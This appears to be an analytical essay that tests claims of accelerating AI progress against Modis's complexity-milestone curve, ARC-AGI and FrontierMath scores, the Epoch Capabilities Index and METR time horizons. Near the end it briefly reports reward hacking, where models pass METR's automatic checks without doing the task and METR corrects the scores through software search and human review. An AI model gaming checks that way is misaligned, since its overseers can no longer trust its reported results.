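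Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, gathered 302 events from sources that included Carl Sagan, *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and grouped them into 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. An S-curve and an exponential both fitted the milestones, and he preferred the S-curve. Kurzweil used the data for one of the central charts in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, but drew the opposite conclusion. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the data could be either the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity.

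Modis acknowledges the lists' weaknesses. Only Sagan's covered the whole period with dates. The Nobel laureate biochemist Paul Boyer supplied events without dates, so Modis added the dates himself. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and one source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

Better lists would not remove the main problem, which Carroll calls presentism. People remember recent events in more detail and rank them higher. Suppose a list contains events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The intervals are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so history seems to speed up tenfold with each event. This pattern appears whenever the number of events people remember per century falls in proportion to how long ago they happened. Somebody who made such a list in 1900 would have found the same acceleration, ending in 1900.

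Carroll tried to avoid this bias by counting only events in which units at one level combined into a new kind of unit. Atoms formed self-replicating molecules, which led to single cells, then to complex cells with other cells inside them, then to multicellular organisms and finally to a collective human intelligence. When he plotted the intervals in Kurzweil's way, they showed no clear pattern. This doesn't refute acceleration, because the list is short and several of the dates are guesses. He chose the internet to mark collective intelligence, and called that choice "just a random guess". He also found that an event can't be plotted until the next one has happened, which becomes important once AI is the latest event.

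### Modis adds AI to the chart

The 2025 paper covers only human history, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to AI, which Modis dates to 2023. He assembled 128 events from Sagan's calendar, Boyer, a list he wrote with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 events proposed by ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, and two of them and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions. He then sorted the events into time bins that widen geometrically going back in time and averaged the dates within each cluster, which left 14 milestones.

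Modis defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumes that all 14 are equally important, so the added complexity is

ΔC = I/ΔT

where I is the same constant for every milestone and ΔT is the number of years to the next one. A milestone followed quickly by another scores high. With I set to 1, which matches the units of his forecasts, his dates give these values for the most recent milestones. The last three rows are his projections.

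| No. | Milestone | Year | Years to next | ΔC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Renaissance, printing | 1458 | 311 | 0.003 |
| 10 | Industrial revolution | 1769 | 127 | 0.008 |
| 11 | Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1896 | 55 | 0.018 |
| 12 | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1951 | 44 | 0.023 |
| 13 | Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 0.036 |
| 14 | AI, big data, social media | 2023 | 29 | 0.035 |
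| 15 | Unknown | 2052 | 40 | 0.025 |
| 16 | Unknown | 2092 | 71 | 0.014 |

He fits these values with the slope of a logistic curve, which is shaped like a bell:

ΔC(x) = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x−x₀)))·(1 + e^(α(x−x₀)))]

Here x is the milestone's number, M is the final cumulative total, α sets the steepness and x₀ marks the peak. The fit puts x₀ at 13.75, between the internet and AI, with R² = 0.985. R² measures how much of the variation in the data a curve accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. A second fit, to the 56 events that appear at least twice in the data, puts the peak at 13.71. Together the fits place the next milestone of comparable importance in 2050–2052. Modis suggests it could combine advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

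Modis expects a bell-shaped curve because of an analogy with entropy, or disorder. Cream resting on coffee is easy to describe, and so is the final uniform mixture, but the swirls in between are complicated. Complexity therefore rises and then falls, while disorder only increases. He notes that world population growth peaked in 1997, about 25 years before his complexity curve, which is roughly how long a newborn takes to start contributing, but he doesn't claim that this proves a causal link. In a follow-up, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), Modis calls the milestone method a heuristic and leaves open whether acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

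### AI has a date but no data point

The value for AI in the table is a projection. Under Modis's rule, AI's complexity depends on how many years pass before milestone 15, which hasn't happened yet, so he fits the curve to only 13 points. AI affects the fit only through its date, which ends the internet's interval. The calculation doesn't include what AI systems can do or how fast they are improving.

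The choice of date therefore matters a great deal. Modis says he dates milestones from when society began to feel their effects, which makes 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, a reasonable choice. But he groups AI with big data and social media, whose effects people felt years earlier. 2012 could also be justified, because a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin that year and set off the present wave of AI research. Using 2012 would shorten the internet's interval from 28 years to 17 and raise its value from 0.036 to 0.059, well above the fitted curve's peak of 0.038.

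An ordinary least-squares refit with the 2012 date no longer shows a peak. The curve fits better the later its midpoint is placed, and a plain exponential fits best. The evidence that complexity is peaking therefore depends on which of two dates, 11 years apart, is used for AI's arrival.

Even with the 2023 date, the peak can be located only loosely from the data. A curve with a gentler slope that peaks at milestone 15.5 instead of 13.75 fits the 13 values equally well (R² = 0.987). On that curve, the next milestone comes in about 2043 and the pace is still rising afterward. A high R² means little here because the five latest values are so much larger than the rest that they almost completely determine it. A plain exponential has an R² of 0.98 even though it overstates the value for the domestication of fire almost fifty-fold.

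The published forecast also contains a small discrepancy. The parameters for the main fit give AI a value of 0.038, but the paper's table lists 0.035. Using 0.038 would move the next milestone from 2052 to 2049. This matters much less than the uncertainty about the peak.

### Equal importance and the choice of events

Modis assumes that the milestones are equally important because the rule works only if they are. In 2002 Modis argued that the greatest events should differ little in importance relative to their average, and the 2026 follow-up defends the assumption by arguing that each milestone reshaped later human development. Both arguments may be roughly right, but the fit needs more than rough equality. If the internet mattered half as much as the other milestones, its value would fall to 0.018, below that of the nuclear age, and the peak would already have passed. If it mattered twice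 as much, its value would be 0.071 and the curve would still be climbing.

Modis rates AI as comparable in importance to the internet, the transistor and the printing press. Anyone who expects AGI would dispute that rating, and the chart can't settle the disagreement because Modis built it on the assumption that these milestones are equally important.

How the events are grouped also affects the result. Milestone 12 combines nuclear energy, the structure of DNA, the transistor and Sputnik. If the atomic bomb (1945) and the structure of DNA (1953) counted as separate milestones, the eight years between them would give a value of 0.125, more than three times the fitted maximum. The order of events has changed between versions of the list. In the 2012 list, *Homo sapiens* appeared about 555,000 years ago, before the domestication of fire, whereas in the 2025 list fire comes first, at 700,000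 years ago. Changes that far back barely affect the fit, but they show how much freedom the compiler has.

Presentism may explain the rising part of the curve. From fire to the transistor, each of Modis's milestones is on average about 2.4 times closer to the year 2000 than the one before it. This pattern would appear if people remembered fewer events from the more distant past. It would also appear if the bins used to group events widened geometrically, since each bin tends to supply one milestone. In 2002 Modis explained that he chose the bins so that each would contain one cluster, because the clusters became obvious when he plotted the data at different scales.

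When a woman told Modis that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He responds to the memory problem by arguing that the greatest events are remembered over time, and that the forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to forget a milestone of that rank. This is a fair reply about forgetting, but it doesn't address the bins or the tendency to rank recent events higher. The spacing from the Renaissance to the transistor is also as even as in the earlier record, with each milestone between 2.1 and 2.4 times closer to 2000 than the last.

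### What milestone numbers do to the curve

Modis numbered the horizontal axis of his chart by milestone instead of by year because recent events are so close together that no logistic curve in calendar time could fit them. As a result, the exponential version of his 2002 forecast is superexponential in calendar time. Its next intervals between milestones were 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on, each less than half the one before. These add up to about 25 years, at which point the forecast would reach a singularity, with infinitely many milestones having occurred.

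Modis compares an S-curve with a singularity but not with ordinary exponential growth. If the number of milestones per year rose by a fixed percentage each year, ΔC would follow a straight line on his axis, because the rate would increase in proportion to the count. A straight line through the last five values, from the Renaissance to the internet, has an R² of 0.97 and fits those five slightly better than his curve does. It implies that milestones become about 0.8% more frequent each year and that the next one will come in about 2047. The line can't describe earlier history, where it would fall below zero. But over the centuries that drive his forecast, the data are as compatible with a steady exponential as with a peak.

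The paper also blurs the difference between complexity and additions to it. ΔC is the complexity a milestone adds, and it is always positive because I and ΔT are both positive. When ΔC falls, complexity therefore still grows, but more slowly, as Modis described it in 2002. The 2025 paper treats the same bell curve as complexity itself and concludes that complexity is about to decline. Under the formula, only the frequency of milestones can decline.

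### The forecast of 2033

Modis has published forecasts from this method for more than two decades, so we can check them. In 2002 he reported a confidence level of 70% for the S-curve and 30% for the exponential. These levels measure how well each curve fit the data, and neither was a bad fit by the usual statistical standards. His stronger argument was that the exponential led to absurd forecasts, such as turning points only five days apart within 25 years.

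In 2012, Modis gave dates for the next milestones under each curve. The exponential put them in 2009, 2015 and 2018, while the S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. He saw no obvious candidate for a milestone at the time and took that as support for the S-curve. An update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2020), noted that the exponential's first three dates (by then revised to 2008, 2015 and 2018) had passed without a milestone. Modis expected a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering in about 2033.

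The exponential failed that test, which is evidence against Kurzweil's reading of the same data. But the milestone that Modis now recognises came in 2023, 14 years after the exponential's date and ten years before the S-curve's. Modis's S-curve forecast was closer, but a ten-year error is still large for a predicted interval of 38 years.

Modis's method accommodates the missed forecast by moving the peak rate of change to a later date. In 2002 he placed the fastest change in about 1990 and said the pace would decline from then on. His 2025 fit puts the peak three-quarters of the way from the internet to AI, or around 2016 if one interpolates between their dates. Modis finds it encouraging that the internet, once forecast to be at the top of the curve, now lies only slightly before it. One could equally say that his 2002 forecast put the start of the slowdown a generation too early.

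Modis also writes that people instantly recognised most milestones, such as the internet and AI. Yet in 2012, the year of the image-recognition result, he wrote that there was no obvious candidate for a milestone. If 2012 becomes the accepted date for AI, he will have missed a milestone in the year it happened.

Other researchers interpret history on this scale differently. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) separates a slowdown in the early universe from an acceleration that points towards a singularity this century. Modis's original study assumed that one law had governed complexity since the Big Bang, and the 2025 version avoids that assumption by starting with fire.

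His curve can next be tested when somebody identifies milestone 15. If that milestone arrives around 2050, AI's value will be about 0.036 and the curve's peak will still hold. If an equally important event came in 2030, AI's interval would be seven years and its value 0.14, almost four times the fitted maximum.

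## Benchmark scores and capability indices

Benchmarks measure what AI systems can do, which Modis's curve does not. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it solves. The best scores, plotted by year, tend to trace an S-curve, so there are many examples of the flattening that the objection predicts. But scores can't go above 100%, which means they have to flatten near that limit whether or not the models have stopped improving.

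### Why steady improvement gives an S-shaped score

Psychologists developed a formula for exam results that researchers now apply to AI. The version in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), an analysis by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, is:

p = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a problem or, for a whole benchmark, the share of problems it is expected to solve. The model's ability is θ, and b is the difficulty of the problem or benchmark on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope a sets how fast the score climbs around that point, and it is large when the problems are about equally hard. The function σ is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1.

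In the table below, ability rises by one unit a year. The easy test has a difficulty of 3 and the hard test has a difficulty of 8. Both have a slope of 1.

| Year (and ability) | Easy test | Log-odds, easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | −3 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 11.9% | −2 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 26.9% | −1 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 73.1% | 1 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 88.1% | 2 | 4.7% |
| 6 | 95.3% | 3 | 11.9% |
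| 7 | 98.2% | 4 | 26.9% |
| 8 | 99.3% | 5 | 50.0% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 6 | 73.1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 7 | 88.1% |

Scores on the easy test rise 23 points between years 3 and 4 but only about one point between years 7 and 8, although the models improve equally in both periods. Converting scores to log-odds removes this distortion. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of problems solved divided by the share failed, ln(p/(1 − p)). Under the formula, they equal a(θ − b), so equal changes in ability produce equal changes in log-odds.

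A real plateau is also hard to detect on a test near its ceiling. If ability stopped at 7, scores on the easy test would stay at 98.2% instead of reaching 99.9% by year 10, a difference that luck or a few errors in the answer key could hide. On the hard test, the same models would stay at 27% instead of rising to 88%.

### ARC-AGI-2 in log-odds

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in a series devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. A model must infer a rule from a few pairs of inputs and outputs and apply it to a new input. Leading models scored 3.0% in May 2025, 84.6% in February 2026, 92.5% in July and 95.0% in September, though the last figure comes from OpenAI itself. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in a test by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, according to thezvi's post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

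| Date | Score | Odds | Log-odds | Gain per month | Log-odds with a 96% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | 0.03 | −3.48 | | −3.43 |
| Feb 2026 | 84.6% | 5.5 | 1.70 | 0.58 | 2.00 |
| July 2026 | 92.5% | 12.3 | 2.51 | 0.16 | 3.27 |
| Sept 2026 | 95.0% | 19.0 | 2.94 | 0.22 | 4.55 |
| Nov 2026 | 95.8% | 22.8 | 3.13 | 0.09 | 6.17 |

Scores rose 81.6 points in the first nine months and 11.2 in the next nine, about a seventh as much. In log-odds, which have no upper limit, the gains are 5.18 and 1.42, so the second is a little over a quarter of the first. The 100% limit on scores therefore explains only part of the slowdown. If log-odds are taken as a direct measure of skill, skill at these puzzles grew less than a third as fast after February.

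One reason not to read the figures so literally is that they come from systems with different running costs, which alone can change a score substantially. OpenAI launched a cheaper model, Sol, alongside Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Sol scored 85.8% at $0.13 a task, against Astra's 95.8% at $0.50. That gap is 1.33 in log-odds, almost as large as the whole gain since February. The choice of July model also matters. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% that month, and using that figure shrinks the gain from February to July by a third.

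Flawed problems could also distort the late gains. If some puzzles have a wrong answer in the key, or more than one reasonable answer, a perfect solver scores below 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that some benchmarks have high error rates, which cap the achievable score. The last column of the table assumes a cap of 96%, as an illustration rather than a finding about ARC-AGI-2. With that cap, the second nine months bring a gain of 4.17, not far short of the first period's 5.44, and the monthly pace since February has risen from 0.25 to 0.64 to 0.81. Whether progress in 2026 was slowing down or speeding up therefore depends on an assumption about four puzzles in a hundred. The smallest steps mean little in any case, because on a test with 100 problems the rise from 95.0% to 95.8% would be less than one problem.

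Systems can also keep improving in ways the top score doesn't show. ARC Prize runs a separate public competition on ARC-AGI-2, whose winning programs can run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, a gain of 3.5 in log-odds. Much of that gain came while the best commercial models' scores were rising slowly above 90%.

### Old tests fill up and new ones start near zero

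Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the revised version of Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 then reached about 75%, and Claude Fable 5, released in June, reached 88%. The Opus 4.5 score probably understates the best models' ability at the time, since Ho and colleagues cite an analysis in which Claude models were typically strong at coding and weak at mathematics. Even so, scores rose through most of the test's range within months.

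Scores on ARC-AGI-3 were then only starting to rise. The benchmark puts a model into simple turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 environments. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.43% when ARC Prize analysed its failures, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. A common failure was mistaking an unfamiliar game for Tetris or Breakout and playing by the wrong rules.

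Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose quickly. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto lists 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and extrapolates that the test would be saturated by the end of the year. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, or 99.9% with a different setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The scoring rule makes this climb look steeper than the underlying improvement. Each level a model completes earns the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions, capped at 100%. A model that completes every level scores about 6% if it needs four times as many actions as the human baseline, 25% if it needs twice as many, and 100% if it needs the same number. Halving the number of actions therefore quadruples the score until the model matches the baseline. A steady gain in efficiency would look like a rapid rise followed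 by a plateau, although scores also depend on how many levels a model completes.

Scores also depend on the test setup. In ARC Prize's original test, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action and scored 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI got 38.3% from the same model by letting it keep its reasoning and summarise older material. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% or 100%, depending on the setup. A chart that mixed the two kinds of setup could show an apparent leap in ability that came entirely from the software around the model. Faisal reports that the highest score in the standard setup is 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

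Developers may also prepare for a particular test. Anthropic built Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder reports that the model's improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, a private benchmark of similar puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. These results suggest that part of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 was specific to the genre, though they don't show that Anthropic trained on the benchmark's own tasks.

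Models have approached the maximum score on one test after another, which shows that their ability keeps rising but not that it is rising exponentially. Designers choose each new test because current models fail it, so scores start near zero and then climb. This pattern would look much the same at almost any rate of growth.

Suppose five tests are released one after another, and AI systems take a year to go from the bottom to the top of each test's scale. If the tests' difficulties are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, ability is growing linearly. If they are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, it is growing exponentially. If they are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and 1.94, it is approaching a ceiling of 2. The five percentage curves look identical in all three cases if the range of difficulty within each test shrinks or widens in line with the gaps between tests. Ho and colleagues similarly argue that several benchmarks reaching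 their maximum scores in quick succession may be misleading evidence of acceleration unless one knows how their difficulties compare. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 early in 2027, and a low first score on it will be as weak a guide to the speed of progress as the high final score on ARC-AGI-3.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to measure those distances using models that have taken more than one test. Suppose model X scores 50% on an easy test, model Y scores 95% on it and 50% on a harder one, and model Z scores 95% on the harder one. If both tests have a slope of 1, Y's ability is 2.94 units above the easy test's difficulty and equal to the harder test's. The harder test is therefore 2.94 units harder, and Z is 5.89 units ahead of X, although X and Z never took the same test.

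Ho and colleagues, of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated the abilities of 179 models from 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. They chose the abilities, benchmark difficulties and slopes that predict those scores with the smallest squared error, leaving out any model with three or fewer results. Since only differences between ability and difficulty affect the predictions, they had to choose a zero and a unit for the scale, and took both from an old benchmark called WinoGrande. The method doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't force ability to rise steadily over time, but estimated ability at the frontier still rose steadily, by about 0.55 units a year.

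Epoch AI rescales the public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes 0.55 of the original units roughly 13 points. Unlike a percentage, the index has no maximum.

A single number can't describe every ability. In the 2025 study, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that required looking at images. The predictions were reasonably good on average, accounting for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. Scores at the top of the scale are less certain, because few models have done well on the newest tests and Ho and colleagues think the method somewhat overestimates those tests' difficulty. In Epoch AI's table, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 159.3 to 165.8, which is more than twice as wide as o1's and covers over five months of progress at the recent rate.

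### The index since GPT-4

The index rose about 41 points in three and a half years, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Most of that gain came after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has since advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training.

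The same table shows no sign of a slowdown as of June 2026. The record score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). During the second period, ARC-AGI-2 scores went from rising steeply to leveling off, but the index, which draws on many other tests, kept rising at about the same rate.

Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the record holder in November 2026, with a score of 174. That would be a seven-point rise in about two months, more than twice the usual pace. Some of the rise may come from recalculation, because Epoch refits the whole index as results arrive, which changes older scores. GPT-4 has been listed at 125.8, 126.2 and, in Globaia's version, 122. Growth rates are more reliable when both scores come from the same version of the index.

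Whether a straight line on this index shows exponential or flattening progress depends on what a point represents. Epoch AI calls the scale linear in the sense that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the score. When Epoch launched the index, for instance, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete.

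The same ECI chart is consistent with exponential, linear or flattening growth in the value of what a model can do. Suppose the index rises 14 points a year for three years. If every five points double that value, it grows about sevenfold a year and about 340-fold overall. If every point adds the same amount of value, growth is linear. If every 14 points close half of the remaining distance to some maximum, value gets 87.5% of the way there in three years and is levelling off. As with Elo ratings in chess, a constant gain on the ECI multiplies a model's odds of solving the problems on any given benchmark by a constant factor. The index doesn't show whether those odds or the points themselves are closer to what people mean by progress towards AGI.

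### Epoch's test for acceleration

A change in the index's growth rate is meaningful even when a point has no agreed value. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, but warned that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues found a similar 1.95-fold acceleration, just below their twofold detection threshold. In simulations with no acceleration, their method still reported one 38% of the time.

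In April 2026 Epoch ran a more careful comparison. It used four measures:

- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the measure and t is the time since its first data point.

| Curve | Formula | What it allows |
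|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | One constant speed |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new speed for reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of speed |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c·ln t), c ≥ 0 | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | Acceleration set by the exponent |
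| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct), c > 0 | Speed that multiplies by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite value on a finite date |

A curve with more adjustable parameters can always fit past data more closely, so Epoch tested the curves on data not used to fit them, using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to results up to June 2024, predicted later results and measured the error. It then repeated the process, adding one result at a time, until it reached the end of the data. Epoch chose in advance to rank the curves by their average error over the following six months, although it also checked shorter and longer periods. It prepared the data in four ways so that a burst of releases would not be mistaken for faster progress, and tested whether dropping a few observations changed which curve ranked first.

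Progress sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning split predicted these best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the accelerating curves came close on individual measures, so Epoch says it can't pin down the exact growth rate. Despite the curve's name, the test can't establish that reasoning caused the speedup, because companies began to use more computing power on each answer and to rely more on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, within the same few months. The split also benefits from hindsight, since someone picking curves in early 2024 wouldn't have known to put one there.

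A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on working under those conditions. That may be why progress didn't speed up, but the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis might also have missed a real change.

None of the eight curves has a ceiling. Five can only bend upward because Epoch constrained them to, and the single line can't bend at all. The reasoning split and the piecewise line could have shown a slowdown, but only as a switch to a lower constant speed. So Epoch tested whether progress had sped up, not whether it follows an S-curve. An S-curve also accelerates on an ordinary axis until its midpoint, so the result is compatible with a ceiling further up. It is much harder to reconcile with these three measures having passed their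 inflection points by early 2026.

The best-fitting curve, made of two straight lines, implies that progress sped up once and then held its new pace, whereas a feedback loop of AI improving AI would make it speed up continually. If the speedup came from a one-off change of method, it could also fade. For example, if companies began reinforcement learning on small budgets, they could scale it up quickly at first, but the extra speed might fade once it took a large share of their computing power.

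Epoch cautions that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which AI companies have targeted and where models can learn from automatically checked answers. Progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check, and Epoch had no long-running benchmark outside the two fields to test this.

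## The length of tasks AI can complete: exponential and S-curve fits

The time horizon is one of the three measures on which Epoch AI found a speedup. Unlike a benchmark score, it is measured in everyday units of time, based on how long a skilled person needs for the same task. It also has no maximum, so the scale can't cause a plateau. METR's chart of time horizons since 2019 has become the best-known evidence that AI progress is exponential, and the most detailed argument for an S-curve uses the same data.

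### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

To time each task, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, its length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. The original 170 tasks, all of which a program can check, range from small steps in everyday programming to machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours.

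METR then gives a model the tools it needs and runs it six times on each task, up to a limit on time and text. The success rate falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to that decline:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which p = 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which p = 80% on the same curve.

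For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.58 with natural logarithms. On that curve, the model has a 94% chance of completing a three-minute task and a 33% chance of completing a 16-hour one.

Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using only models that were at the frontier when they came out. The line's slope gives the doubling time. For example, METR put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, released 877 days later, at 214 minutes. That is 5.9 doublings, or one every 148 days.

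METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it to mean how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, according to the same paper. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of a given difficulty, not the chance of success on each one. The first estimate of GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

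### From minutes to a working week

In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models. The table's values for GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from that release. The o1, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 values come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the Mythos value comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last row is less exact and comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays The Information's account of METR's November update.

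| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | added May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |
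| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | |

The estimated doubling time depends on the start date of the fit. The original paper found seven months for 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR got 196.5 days for the whole series but 89 days for models released since 2024. According to Faisal, the November update puts it at 3.6 months. Doubling every 196.5 days is growth of about 3.6-fold a year, doubling every 89 days is about 17-fold, and doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold.

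The November rate is slower than the 89-day doubling time, but it comes from a different set of tasks, so the difference alone isn't evidence of a slowdown. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, also put growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing power. That slowdown hadn't happened by November.

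### Few long tasks and wide intervals

To put an upper limit on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. It raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, but the best models soon solved many of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as "nearly saturated". Metavert notes that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR labels any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

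The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range. Lee quotes METR researcher David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The jump from about 6 to 12 hours in two months could be a real acceleration or a lucky result on a handful of tasks.

With so few long tasks, how cheating is scored matters a great deal. Models sometimes pass the automatic check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses software to search for such runs, then has several people review them and correct the scores. If a model passes three of the five longest tasks and the reviewers decide that two of those passes were cheating, its success rate on those tasks drops from 60% to 20%. Scoring can also be too harsh. Metavert describes cases from January 2026 in which agents lost credit for aiming at a score threshold that their instructions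 had told them to reach.

Other critics doubt that the tasks measure the right thing. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR acknowledges much of the first point. Its tasks are self-contained, and the people it times have less background knowledge than an employee would, so it probably overestimates how long the tasks would take a professional.

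If an error of that kind made every recorded time three times too long, the true horizons would be a third as long, but their doubling time would be the same. The doubling time changes only if the proportional error grows with task length. For example, if true length were the recorded length in minutes raised to the power 0.8, a 3.6-month doubling time would become 4.5 months, and growth would be slower but still exponential.

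In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 gives a 95% horizon of just under two minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. The 99% figure isn't believable because a few broken tasks could produce it, which is partly why METR declines to report 99% horizons. Marcus agrees that the 80% line has the same general shape as the 50% line, so his objection is mainly about how useful today's models are. If the 80% line keeps the same doubling time as the 50% line, it will reach any given task length later.

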